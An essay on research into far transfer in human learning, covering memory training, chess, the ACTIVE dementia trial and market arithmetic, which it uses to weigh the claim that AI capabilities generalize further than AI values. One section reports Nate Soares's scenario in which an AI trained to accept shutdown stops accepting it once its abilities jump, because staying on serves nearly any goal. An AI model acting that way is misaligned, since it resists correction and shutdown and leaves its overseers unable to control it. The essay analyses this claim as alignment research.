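# Far transfer in human learning and whether AI capabilities generalize further than AI values

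## What far transfer is, and what is predicted about AI

In the psychology of learning, transfer is the effect that learning one thing has on performance at another. Near transfer is transfer to a task that closely resembles the trained one, as when someone who can drive a car quickly learns to drive a van. Far transfer is transfer to a task or setting that shares little with the trained one. If chess lessons made children better at arithmetic, that would be far transfer. Psychologists have run experiments on transfer since 1901, and have often found that training improves a surprisingly narrow range of skills. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes a college student who practised for well over a year and increased the number of digits he could repeat back from about seven to 70 or more, but could still repeat back only about seven letters.

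Some writers on AI expect a different pattern in machines. They think a trained system's capabilities (what it is able to do) will carry over into situations unlike anything in its training, while its values will not. Values here means what a system tends to pursue or refuse, as its conduct shows, including any constraints its developers trained into it. If human skills transfer so little beyond the situations in which people learned them, it seems odd to expect machine skills to transfer further, and odder to expect them to do so without the system's values. Whether the human findings count against this prediction depends on the details of the findings and the prediction, starting with what the experimenters measured.

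### The experiments of 1901

Around 1900 many educators believed in formal discipline, the doctrine that studying hard subjects such as Latin strengthened general powers of attention and learning, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the idea behind it in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). They measured people's performance on one task, trained them on a similar one until they had clearly improved at it, and then measured them on the first task again.

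In the experiment they described most fully, six people estimated the area of each paper shape in a mixed pile, using a card with squares of 1, 25 and 100 square centimetres as a guide. Some of the shapes were rectangles of nearly identical proportions, and others were triangles, circles and irregular figures of about the same size. Each person then practised by guessing the areas of paper rectangles, checking the true figure after every guess, for roughly one to two thousand guesses. Afterwards they estimated the areas of the shapes in the mixed pile again.

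On the triangles, circles and odd shapes, four of the six people improved, and their average errors fell to 19, 70, 75 and 83 percent of their old level. The other two got worse, one of them by 75 percent. Five of the six did better on rectangles of the practised shape than on the other shapes. In a companion experiment, two people practised judging lines between half an inch and an inch and a half long until their errors fell to 22 and 25 percent of their starting level. On lines of 6 to 12 inches, one of them did exactly as well as before, and the other's total error rose from 7.5 inches to 11. Across all the experiments, Thorndike and Woodworth found that gains generally shrank as the test moved away from the practised size and shape.

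Thorndike and Woodworth called these studies rough, and most of the comparisons rest on a handful of people. They reported retesting untrained people in only one group of experiments, the third, in which people practised marking words that contained certain letters. The eight untrained people were somewhat faster the second time and missed more words, so repeating a test can by itself shift the scores.

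Thorndike and Woodworth's explanation, which has outlasted their data, was that "spread of practice occurs only where identical elements are concerned", meaning that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the tasks share parts. An element could be a piece of knowledge. One woman, N., knew almost nothing about square centimetres when she began, and her average error on four of the test shapes was 22.7. After she looked at sample squares for two minutes, it fell to 8.8, and 28 rounds of practice with rectangles then reduced it only to 6.0. An element could also be a habit. The person whose error on odd shapes fell to 19 percent had noticed that their guesses were consistently off in one direction and learned to correct for it, which works for circles as well as rectangles. Among the people who practised marking words containing both *e* and *s*, accuracy improved most clearly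 on words with *s* and *p* and words with *e* and *r*, each of which shares a letter with the practised pair.

A weakness of the theory is that nobody has a way to count elements in advance. In a well-known experiment from 1908, two groups of children threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water, and one group also heard an explanation of how water bends light. Both groups did equally well at that depth, but when the experimenters moved the target to 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation did much better. The National Research Council treats this as a case of learning with understanding, which the theory of identical elements had neglected. A defender of the theory could answer that the principle of refraction was itself the shared element. But if ideas and principles count as elements, the theory can explain almost any success after the fact. It does firmly exclude a general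 strengthening of the mind, and the 1901 data are stronger evidence on that question. Everyone had the same kind of practice, so a general benefit should have appeared in everyone, but some people showed no benefit at all.

### How far is far

The phrase "shares little with" is loose, which is partly why people have argued about far transfer for a century. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), replaced the single scale from near to far with nine dimensions. Three concern what a person transfers, and six concern the change of setting. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, illustrates the six with a student who learns basic genetics in an introductory biology course and then, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. The review doesn't apply the other three dimensions to this student, so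 the first three rows below are filled in here.

| Dimension | What varies | The genetics student |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | How general the learning is, from a fixed procedure to a broad principle | A principle: how parents pass on traits |
| Performance change | What ought to improve: speed, accuracy or the choice of approach | Accuracy of an estimate |
| Memory demands | Whether the learner only carries out a step, or must also recall it and see that it applies | High: nobody mentions the course |
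| Knowledge domain | Subject matter | Near: genetics both times |
| Physical context | Place | Far: a classroom, then a family gathering |
| Temporal context | Time since learning | Fairly near: the same semester |
| Functional context | Purpose | Changed: coursework, then a real child |
| Social context | Learning and acting alone or with others | Near: one person learns, one person explains |
| Modality | Form of the task | Far: reading and exam questions, then conversation |

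The student's task is therefore near on some dimensions and far on others, and her success may depend on a dimension that an experimenter never considered. Barnett and Ceci concluded that much of the dispute involved comparing "apples and oranges", and that there is good evidence for transfer under some conditions but no good evidence either way under others.

Psychologists have not settled the matter since. Douglas Detterman, whom Bransford and Schwartz quote at length in *Rethinking Transfer*, concluded in 1993 that transfer is rare and depends on how similar two situations are. In *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026) still find little agreement on when skills generalize, partly because researchers mean different things by "context". Their own experiment shows that even a small change can matter. In it,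 241 people played a simple strategy game, some with fixed rules and some with rules that changed every 50 moves. Players who trained on the fixed version did worse after switching to the changing one, even though the screen always displayed the current rules. Some of that decline must come from the changing version itself being harder.

### What else can look like transfer

A person who trains at one task and then does well at another may have become a faster learner without carrying over any particular skill. Thorndike and Woodworth recognized this possibility, but they measured how well people did on a single test, so they would have missed practice that made someone no better at a new task at first but quicker to improve at it. Bransford and Schwartz think researchers have missed a good deal of transfer in this way. They compare the usual test of transfer to a sequestered jury, because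 the person works on a problem alone, without books, colleagues or a second try.

In one of their studies, fifth graders and college students had to plan how to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups did badly. None of the college students considered the risk that chicks would imprint on the humans who fed them. The experimenters then asked participants what they would want to find out. The children tended to ask how big eagles are and what they eat, while the students asked what kind of ecosystem supports them and whether today's threats are the same as the original ones. Bransford and Schwartz read those questions as a sign that earlier study had prepared the students to learn about eagles. They may be right, but the students were also years older and came from the part of the population that goes to college. Comparing two existing groups cannot separate these differences from the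 effect of what the students had studied.

That difficulty is a general one, called a selection effect, in which someone mistakes a difference between groups that existed before training for a result of it. *Associations of calligraphy practice with executive function and transfer* compares professional calligraphers with beginners on tests of attention and self-control. It treats any difference as an association and does not credit it to the practice. People with steady attention may be more likely to stay with calligraphy. The remedy is to assign people to training at random. It also helps to give the comparison group an equally engaging activity, which makes it an active control group, because people who expect to improve may try harder on the second test.

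Selection effects are especially hard to rule out in research on mental skills because scores on different mental tests are correlated. People with large vocabularies also tend to be good at arithmetic and at puzzles with shapes. The general factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of this correlation. It describes differences between people, so it doesn't show how training would change any one of them. Similarly, people with long arms tend to have long legs, but lengthening someone's arms would not lengthen their legs. People who score high on the general factor also tend to learn new tasks faster, so a general ability to learn can exist and differ between people even if no training produced it.

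Thorndike and Woodworth correctly reasoned that a correlation between two abilities would prove nothing about transfer, since inborn capacities could cause it, whereas the absence of a correlation would rule transfer out. They believed an unpublished study of Columbia University students had shown no correlation, but later tests of broader groups found positive correlations almost everywhere. Researchers therefore have to use the slower method of training people and testing them before and after.

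### The transfer ratio

To compare one training study with another it helps to have a number, however rough. The transfer ratio is

transfer ratio = gain on the untrained test ÷ gain on the trained task,

with both gains in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, and dividing by it puts tests with different points systems on one scale. Take an invented case. A group practises a memory game on which scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and it improves by 8 points more than a control group, a gain of 0.80. On a distant reasoning test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the same people improve by 0.6 of a point more than the controls, a gain of 0.04. The ratio is 0.04 ÷ 0.80, or 0.05. A twentieth of the trained gain reached the distant test.

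The ratio is uninformative when the trained gain is close to zero. A gain of 0.04 on both the trained task and the distant one gives a perfect ratio of 1, but both gains may be noise. Research on LOGO, a simple programming language, had a similar problem. Several studies in the 1980s tested whether LOGO lessons improved children's thinking, and many found no benefit. But many had never checked whether the children had learned LOGO, and later researchers who did check often found that the children had not learned enough to have anything to transfer. Studies that made sure the children had learned LOGO did find transfer to related tasks.

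Measured transfer also depends on when the first test is given. Two women in the 1901 experiments, C. and N., practised judging lines of 6 to 12 inches and were tested on lines of 15 to 24 inches. The reports give no standard deviations, but transfer can be estimated from the share of error each woman removed. C. removed 86 percent of her error on the practised lines and 71 percent on the longer ones, a ratio of about 0.8. N. removed 90 and 19 percent, a ratio of about 0.2. The two women may have differed in ability to transfer. However, C. took her first test before any practice and N. took hers after eight rounds, so C.'s figure includes the quick early gain from seeing what the true lengths looked like. C.'s first guesses at the longer lines were also all wrong in the same direction, so a single correction could improve them all.

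Gains on two tests may not be comparable even when both are measured in standard deviations. Beginners who all score about the same at an unfamiliar game have a small standard deviation, so an ordinary improvement looks enormous in those units and pushes the ratio towards zero, whatever happened on the distant test. In the word-marking experiments, Thorndike and Woodworth declined to rank their tests because they saw no way to weigh time saved against accuracy lost. The ratio also doesn't capture faster learning unless the distant test gives people a chance to learn. Barnett and Ceci called a single effect size for far transfer "misguided", and their objection applies to the ratio too, which means little without a description of the distance it covers.

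### The prediction about AI

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, predicted in 2022 that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". He expects that some AI system will eventually become highly skilled in fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, and that the aims and restraints its developers gave it will break down at the same time.

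His reason is that many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, so almost any training makes a system more generally competent. Nothing comparable, he argues, pushes its objectives towards the ones its developers want. His main precedent is human evolution. He imagines a company that trains its systems to accept being switched off and to answer moral dilemmas correctly, and concludes that the problem was easy. In his scenario, when a system's abilities suddenly improve, it stops accepting being switched off, because staying on is useful for nearly any goal it might have.

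The claim that capabilities generalize further than values means that a capability has a higher transfer ratio than a value when both are tested equally far from training. The claim would hold if the ratios were 0.05 for the capability and 0.01 for the value, even though hardly anything transferred, and it would fail if they were 0.60 and 0.80, even though the skill transferred widely. A hundred studies of human skills with ratios near 0.05 would be consistent with either outcome, because they measure only the capability's ratio. Evidence about skills does bear on another part of Soares's view, that capabilities will at some point generalize very well. If both ratios stayed tiny, capabilities could still generalize further than values, but the kind of system he worries about would not exist.

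The second number, the ratio for values, is harder to get. It requires a measure of conduct, such as how often a system refuses a harmful request, taken before and after training in both the trained situation and an unfamiliar one. Correct answers to moral questions are not a suitable measure, because a system can give them whatever it tends to pursue, just as a pupil who can explain why cheating is wrong may still cheat. Soares is therefore right to say in advance that he would not count such answers against his view.

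Soares's version is also hard to test early, because he expects the gap to open once systems generalize very well. He concedes that people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects. If an existing model's trained values carried over as well as its trained skills, that would count against the general claim that capabilities generalize further than values, but Soares could still hold that the model did not yet generalize well enough for the gap to open.

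## Chess, music and memory training

Strong chess players have spent years on a demanding mental activity. Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated that reaching a high level takes about 10,000 hours of practice. If hard mental exercise strengthened memory in general, chess masters should have excellent memories.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. After looking for five seconds, the master put about 16 pieces back on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

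Chase and Simon concluded that the master's short-term memory held only about five items, no more than anyone else's, but that his items were larger. Each was a chunk, a familiar group of perhaps four or five pieces that he recognized at a glance, much as a reader recognizes a word without spelling it out. Players put pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more, and Chase and Simon took each burst to be one chunk. The master didn't need to recognize the game to recall the position. In a further test with nine positions from a book of puzzles taken from masters' games, he recalled 83 percent of the pieces in the four positions he recognized and 79 percent in the other five.

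The finding about random boards became a textbook result, although it came from three people, and it turned out to be slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments that had used random boards. The strongest group of players beat the weakest in 12 of them, and the one exception was Chase and Simon's own. The advantage was small. Each additional 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, went with about one more piece on random boards and about five more on real positions. (A player with a lead of 400 points should win roughly nine-tenths of the available points.)

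Gobet and Simon attribute that one extra piece to the players' knowledge of chess patterns, which is a better explanation than chess having slightly improved their memories. A random board sometimes contains a familiar pattern by accident, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them. Their computer model of a chess player, which had learned patterns only from real games, also recalled random boards better as it learned more patterns. The corrected result therefore fits the theory of chunks better than the original result did.

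### Why chess patterns stay in chess

A chess master knows a very large number of very specific patterns. In a second paper, *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (1996), Gobet and Simon defend an estimate of some 50,000 of these patterns, or chunks, which is about the number of words a college-educated person knows. A typical chunk is a white king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2.

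To test whether the exact squares mattered, they showed players mirror images of chess positions. A left-to-right reflection preserves every attack and defence between the pieces but moves the king and his pawns to the other side of the board. Players recalled the reflected positions less well. In the computer model, recall fell from about 65 percent of the pieces to about 53 percent, compared with 23 percent or less on random boards. Pertti Saariluoma, a Finnish psychologist, had earlier swapped two quarters of the board, and players remembered the pieces in those quarters even less well than pieces on random boards.

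Some chess knowledge evidently still applies when a position is mirrored, and players may also store more general relations, such as a bishop attacking a knight that a pawn defends. But if masters can't use part of what they know about a castled king when it is on the other side of the board, very little of that knowledge can help with arithmetic. Thorndike's theory of identical elements implies the same, and chess is an unusual case in which researchers have some idea of what the elements are.

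Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017). This could easily be a selection effect, since quick learners are more likely to take up chess and keep at it. In experiments, children who took chess lessons gained 0.34 standard deviations more overall than children who didn't, and 0.38 more in mathematics. But only one of those experiments gave the other children an equally engaging activity, and in that one the difference was 0.10.

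Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) applied stricter rules in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. They dropped 18 of the 24 chess studies, mostly because those studies relied on questionnaires, let participants choose their own group or had not tested the children beforehand. With three other studies added, the average gain was 0.13. In the three studies with active control groups, it was 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.20. There is no good evidence that chess lessons have a wider benefit, though there is too little data to rule one out.

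### Training working memory

A more direct way to improve the mind than chess lessons would be to train an ability that many other tasks depend on. The favourite candidate has been working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time and work with it. People with good working memories tend to do well at school, at work and on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Psychologists often measure fluid intelligence with puzzles in which people find the missing piece of a pattern.

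In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that working-memory training had raised fluid intelligence (Gf). In their training task, the dual n-back, a person sees a square somewhere on a screen and hears a letter every few seconds, and must press a key whenever the square's position or the letter matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. The number of steps rises as the person improves. Young adults trained for between 8 and 19 days and gained more on a test of fluid intelligence than people who had done no training. Those who trained longest gained most. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, quote the paper's conclusion that "it is possible to improve Gf without practicing the testing tasks themselves".

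This would have been far transfer, since the n-back has no puzzles in it. But the comparison group did nothing between the two tests, so the trained group's expectations alone could have produced the difference.

Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013), in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, repeated the experiment with this problem in mind. They assigned young adults to three groups. One practised the dual n-back for 20 sessions, slightly more than the longest training in 2008. Another spent 20 sessions on visual search, finding a target among distractors, which also got harder as people improved but should not exercise working memory much. The third did no training. All three groups took several tests each of fluid intelligence, working memory and other abilities before, during and after the training period. Using several tests matters because people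 can get better at one kind of puzzle without getting better at reasoning. Both trained groups improved at what they practised, but the n-back group gained no advantage on any of the ability tests.

Other studies got similar results. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes another attempt to repeat the 2008 finding, again with 20 sessions of dual n-back, in which training did not improve cognition or intelligence. Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, trained people on a different kind of memory task. The participants improved at similar tasks with new materials, but their fluid intelligence did not improve. *Training Working Memory for Two Years* summarizes a trial that lasted two years rather than a few weeks. Participants did 40 hours of paid training,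 and their working memory scores improved substantially, but their fluid intelligence rose by a statistically insignificant 0.08 standard deviations.

Defenders of the training have argued that some people benefited even though the averages don't show it. Jaeggi and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that the trainees who improved most at the n-back also tended to improve most at reasoning. Gobet and Sala reply that such a correlation can arise without any transfer, because someone who happens to be alert on the day of the final tests will do well on all of them. They add that if the average effect is really zero and some people gained, the training must have harmed others, which nobody has given a reason to expect.

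### Pooling the experiments

A typical training study has about 20 people in each group, which Sala and colleagues calculate is too few to reliably detect a gain smaller than 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a gain of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. A single study that finds no transfer therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit. A positive result from one small study isn't very informative either, because only a large measured effect would be statistically significant, and an effect that large may be due to luck.

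A meta-analysis averages many studies and gives more weight to the larger ones. Sala and colleagues averaged the results of 14 meta-analyses, which together included 332 samples and 21,968 people. Four covered the effects of working-memory training on other memory tests, with one each for typical children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults. Another four covered the same groups on distant tests, such as reasoning, language and mental speed. The other six covered distant tests after other programmes: three on video games, and one each on music lessons, chess lessons and games that combine mental and physical exercise. Sala and colleagues expressed each gain over the control group in standard deviations.

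The placebo effect and publication bias could both make the average too high. Sala and colleagues removed the placebo effect by keeping only studies with active control groups. Publication bias is the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes. A small study needs a large effect to count as a success, so if the failures are missing, the remaining small studies will report larger gains than the big ones. Sala and colleagues' main method of correcting for this was to plot each study's result against its margin of error, draw a line through the points, and use the line to estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found.

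| Studies included | Memory training, other memory tests | Memory training, distant tests | All programmes, distant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

After both corrections, about two-thirds of the near transfer remained, but the far transfer disappeared. For memory training, the gain on distant tests was 0.4 times the gain on other memory tests before the corrections and about 0.05 times after them. The true transfer ratio is probably even lower, because its denominator is the gain on the trained task itself, which is normally larger than the gain on similar tasks.

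The result is exactly zero partly because of how Sala and colleagues chose among estimates. When the correction for publication bias showed no sign of a positive effect, they generally used the estimate closest to zero. For typical children in studies with active controls, they had estimates of 0.12, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01, none statistically distinguishable from zero, and used 0.01. This rule could also favour training. For action video games, two methods gave clearly negative estimates, the lower one around −0.4, but Sala and colleagues set both aside as implausible and used −0.01. The choice of method makes little difference, because with active controls and no correction, the average over 134 samples was still only 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. There could be a tiny average benefit, but not one large enough to justify weeks of practice.

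On distant tests, the averages for the ten combinations of programme and age group also differed by no more than chance would produce, but near transfer did vary. With active controls and after correction, typical children gained 0.49 on other memory tests and adults only 0.14. Sala and colleagues doubt that even these gains reflect better memory. They suspect that people learn techniques that work on similar tests, like the student who could repeat 70 digits but only seven letters.

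They call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition", which is a stronger claim than their data support. Some of the ten averages with active controls are based on three or four studies, and they concede that the findings strictly apply only to the programmes and populations they examined. They also used only tests given immediately after training. If practice had made people quicker to learn something new later, as Bransford and Schwartz describe, these tests would probably not have detected it.

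Soares expects almost any training to make an AI system more generally competent, because many tasks reward the same habits of thinking. Researchers tested a similar idea in people by training working memory, which they chose because so many tasks depend on it, and people didn't become more generally competent. So the idea doesn't hold for all learning. It could still hold for an AI system trained from scratch, since adults have already had decades to pick up those habits. The experiments don't show whether capabilities generalize further than values, because they didn't measure anyone's conduct.

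### Music lessons and the choice of control group

Much of the case against far transfer depends on active control groups. Sala and Gobet found that children who took music lessons gained 0.25 standard deviations more on tests of mental ability and school subjects than children who did nothing extra, but only 0.03 more than children in active control groups, who did some other activity.

Most of the apparent benefit probably came from the novelty of a new activity and from expecting to improve. The difference between the groups could also be small because both benefited, for example if the comparison children took drama lessons and drama also helps children's minds. But that shared benefit would come from something other than learning music, perhaps regular attention from an adult.

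Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann, who study the psychology of music, reanalysed the experiments with children and reached a more favourable conclusion about music lessons. Gobet and Sala maintain that the effect is close to zero when the control group does another activity.

Jacky Au and colleagues raised a broader objection in 2020. They compared active and passive control groups across many kinds of training and found no meaningful difference in performance. If they are right, there is no placebo effect to remove, and the studies with passive controls should count in full. Gobet and Sala object that Au and colleagues counted some experiments more than once by combining overlapping meta-analyses. They also object that the analysis mixed near transfer with far transfer. They too find little placebo effect in near transfer, but in far transfer they find a placebo effect of up to 0.15 or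 0.20 for memory training.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an active control group. A research group in Padua has run more than ten experiments with one memory programme for older adults, and nearly all of them found medium or large gains, even on tests unlike the training tasks. The control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives. Most people would not expect a questionnaire to improve their reasoning, so this does little to equalize expectations between the groups. Another team compared the same programme with a visual search task that grew harder with practice, and found small near transfer and no far transfer.

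Gobet and Sala have the stronger argument on far transfer. They don't claim that placebo effects occur everywhere, and they found none in video-game training. Even if Au and colleagues were entirely right, the average gain on distant tests would be about 0.12 before correcting for publication bias, far less than the 2008 experiment led people to hope for.

### Transfer that runs one way

*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026), a meta-analysis of 55 studies with 3,492 healthy participants, suggests that some kinds of memory training may still work better than others. Fu and colleagues divided the training into two types and asked whether practice at one helped with the other. In span training, people see or hear a list of items and then recall it. In updating training, which includes the n-back, items keep arriving and people must keep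 replacing what they are holding in mind.

Updating practice improved span tests by 0.18 standard deviations, but span practice improved updating tests by only 0.05, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between these effects was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.073). It was much clearer in participants under 18 (0.36 versus −0.06), although that comparison included only nine studies. In adults the difference was small and could easily be due to chance.

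Fu and colleagues also looked beyond memory, at reasoning, mathematics, mental speed, self-control and school achievement. Updating practice raised these scores by 0.12 and span practice by 0.01. The difference again fell just short of significance (p = 0.076). They conclude that more demanding training transfers more widely.

Sala and colleagues also found a gain of 0.12 on distant tests after memory training, but it fell to 0.03 once they separated active from passive control groups. Fu and colleagues' main analyses don't make that separation, so their 0.12 may be partly or wholly a placebo effect. People who did span training presumably expected to improve too, yet they showed almost no gain, which is some evidence against a placebo effect. But only 11 studies of span training measured anything beyond memory, and the plausible range for its effect also extends to about 0.12. A comparison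 limited to studies with active controls would show whether updating training is an exception.

An asymmetry would also be hard to explain with the simplest form of the theory of identical elements. Two tasks share the same elements whichever one a person learns first, so a theory based only on the overlap predicts equal transfer in both directions. The theory can explain one-way transfer if one task contains the other. Someone who learns to drive a manual car can drive an automatic straight away, but someone who learns in an automatic still has to learn to use the clutch before driving a manual. Similarly, updating may involve everything that span tasks involve, plus replacing old items with new ones.

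Fu and colleagues also describe a plausible alternative that leads to the opposite prediction. If simply holding items in mind is the general skill, span practice would strengthen it most directly and should help updating more than updating practice helps span. Their results favour the first explanation, but the theory of identical elements gave no basis for choosing between the two in advance, because it still has no independent way to identify the elements. If the asymmetry holds up, the transfer ratio from updating to span is also a poor guide to the ratio from span to updating.

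### The ACTIVE trial and dementia

The result that looks most like far transfer comes from ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), a trial of older Americans. In 1998 and 1999 it enrolled 2,802 people aged 65 and over and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group practised speed of processing by finding and identifying objects that appeared on a screen for shorter and shorter times. Another learned memory techniques, a third practised reasoning about patterns in series, and the fourth had no training and no contact with trainers. The training took up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. Those who finished at least eight sessions were then randomly assigned to receive either booster sessions about one and three years after the start or no boosters.

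Twenty years later, Coe, Miller and colleagues looked for dementia diagnoses in records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans (*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, 2026). They had usable records for 2,021 participants. In the control group, 239 of 491 people, almost half, were diagnosed with dementia.

Among people who had speed training and boosters, the hazard ratio was 0.75, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.95. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which people not yet diagnosed with dementia receive a diagnosis, so 0.75 means a rate a quarter lower than in the control group. For people who had speed training without boosters, the ratio was 1.01, or almost no difference. It would be extraordinary if up to 18 sessions of a computer exercise had reduced the rate of dementia diagnoses by a quarter over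 two decades.

The benefit is weaker for the speed group as a whole, with a hazard ratio of 0.87 (confidence interval 0.72 to 1.05). The ratio was 0.85 for the memory group and 0.88 for the reasoning group. None of the three differs reliably from 1, and they are nearly identical. If they reflect a real effect, it seems to come from taking part in any of the programmes, which is the pattern a placebo effect or regular company would produce.

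The case for speed training therefore rests on the subgroup with boosters. It included only people who had completed at least eight sessions, and people who complete a course are likely to be healthier than those who drop out. Among the 47 people in the speed group who didn't complete enough sessions, 55 percent were later diagnosed. The control group includes both kinds of people, so comparing it with the boosted subgroup favours the training. This bias can't fully explain the result, because people who finished just as many of the original sessions but got no boosters did no better than the controls.

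A fairer comparison is between people who finished the speed training and were randomly assigned boosters and those who finished it and were assigned none, since only chance separated the two groups. Of the 264 with boosters, 40 percent were diagnosed, against 46 percent of the 201 without. The hazard ratio was 0.81, with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.00, at the border of statistical significance. Coe and colleagues made the same comparison for memory and reasoning training and found no significant difference, so the evidence for an effect is weak, with one borderline result from three comparisons.

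The analysis plan that Coe and colleagues publicly registered also omitted the boosters. They call this an oversight and note that the boosters were part of the trial's design from the beginning. An earlier analysis at ten years had also linked more sessions of speed training to less dementia, which gave them a reason to examine the boosters. Karlene Ball, a coauthor, owns stock in the company that sells the training and consults for it. None of this shows that the result is wrong, but a trial designed in advance to test the boosters would be much more convincing.

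Insurance records are useful because the diagnoses came from doctors with no part in the trial, and the records continued after people stopped attending tests. But a diagnosis depends on someone noticing a problem and going to a doctor. Coe and colleagues note that people with more education, better access to care or observant relatives are more likely to receive one. Random assignment should spread such people evenly among the original groups, but it can't remove errors in the records, which are correct for about 85 to 90 percent of people with dementia and a similar share of people without it. The records also can't show whether training slowed the disease or only helped people cope well enough to be diagnosed later.

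Whether the result, if real, counts as transfer also depends on that last distinction. If practice at spotting objects quickly made people better at managing their money or remembering appointments, and so kept them below the threshold for a diagnosis, that would be far transfer. If the practice protected the brain from disease, the effect would be closer to the benefit of exercise for the heart than to the transfer of a learned skill.

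Coe and colleagues lean towards the explanation that repeated, increasingly difficult practice activates connections between neurons, but they have no brain measurements from the participants that could confirm it. Another ACTIVE result looks more like ordinary transfer. Six years after the start, people who had speed training had caused fewer car accidents. This transfer is nearer than it may seem, because watching a road for sudden hazards has a good deal in common with picking out objects on a screen.

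## Arithmetic in Indian markets and schools

Chess teachers and memory trainers hoped that practice would improve people's performance on very different tasks. Using a single skill, such as arithmetic, in a new setting seems like a much smaller step. Many children in India work out prices in their heads while selling goods at market stalls, and also learn to do sums on paper at school.

Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, tested whether arithmetic skill carried over between markets and schools. They studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 children from nearby schools with no selling experience. Most of the sellers were 14 or 15, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. Most were still in school, and the rest had attended in the past.

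### Potatoes and onions

The researchers sent assistants to the stalls disguised as ordinary shoppers. Each shopper asked for odd quantities of two goods, for example 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and paid with a 200-rupee note. To complete that sale, a child has to

1. multiply 20 by 0.8 to get 16 rupees for the potatoes;
2. multiply 15 by 1.4 to get 21 rupees for the onions, perhaps as 15 for the first kilogram and 6 for the rest, while remembering the 16;
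3. add 16 and 21 to get 37;
4. subtract 37 from 200 and hand over 163 rupees in change.

If the total was wrong, the shopper asked the child to check it. In Kolkata, 201 children each made three such sales, and 95 to 98 percent of them were right by the second try. Most used no paper.

The shoppers then revealed who they were and gave the children a standard Indian school test. Only 32 percent could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number. Selling onions takes multiplication, addition and subtraction but hardly any division, so subtraction is a fairer comparison. Nearly all the children could give correct change from 200 rupees, but only 54 percent passed the written subtraction of one two-digit number from another. Reading the problems aloud didn't help, as only 43 percent solved spoken subtractions and 3 percent solved a spoken division.

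The researchers repeated the study with 400 working children in Delhi and later with 835 more. For the schoolchildren, they set up a pretend market in the classroom, with plastic goods and plastic money. In the first version, the children could use paper and take as long as they liked. In the second, they had four minutes and no paper, and the problems were about as hard as those in a real market.

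| Task (Delhi) | Working children, % correct | Schoolchildren, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real sales, or pretend sales with paper and no time limit | 96–99 | 51–69 |
| Real sale, or pretend sale with a time limit and no paper | 85 | 10 |
| Written subtraction | 51 | 76 |
| Written division | 15 | 56 |
| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed | 45 | 59 |
| Word problem about shopping, no paper | 36 | 1 |

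Each group did better in the setting it knew, so neither was simply better at arithmetic. The word problem is the most direct comparison of the two groups on market arithmetic, because both got the same question. In it, a boy called Vishal goes shopping with 200 rupees. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes 90, and he buys 450 grams of the peas and 200 grams of the tomatoes. The children had to work out how much money he had left. (He spends 45 rupees on peas and 18 on tomatoes, which leaves 137.)

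The schoolchildren's 10 percent and 1 percent are harder to interpret, because the researchers had taken away their paper as well as changing the problem. When the researchers described sales to schoolchildren and let them use paper, about 96 percent answered correctly. These children could do the arithmetic, but usually by methods too slow for a shop. Some worked out 24 × 8 by writing down eight 24s and adding them, and others made tally marks. On average, each child wrote 102 numbers during the untimed exercises. "They learned an algorithm but didn't understand it," Banerjee told MIT News in *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work* (2025). Even with paper, the children did much worse in the pretend market than on the described sales. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the children struggled to combine several steps, but concede that some may have been too excited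 by the game to concentrate.

Comparing the working children who were still in school with those who had left gives another estimate of transfer from school to market. Those still in school scored 29 percentage points higher on bare subtractions but 2 points lower on the problem about Vishal, and the 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. If schooling caused both differences, its transfer ratio was about −0.07, or effectively zero, using percentage points in place of standard deviations. This estimate is rough because children who stay in school probably differ in other ways from those who leave.

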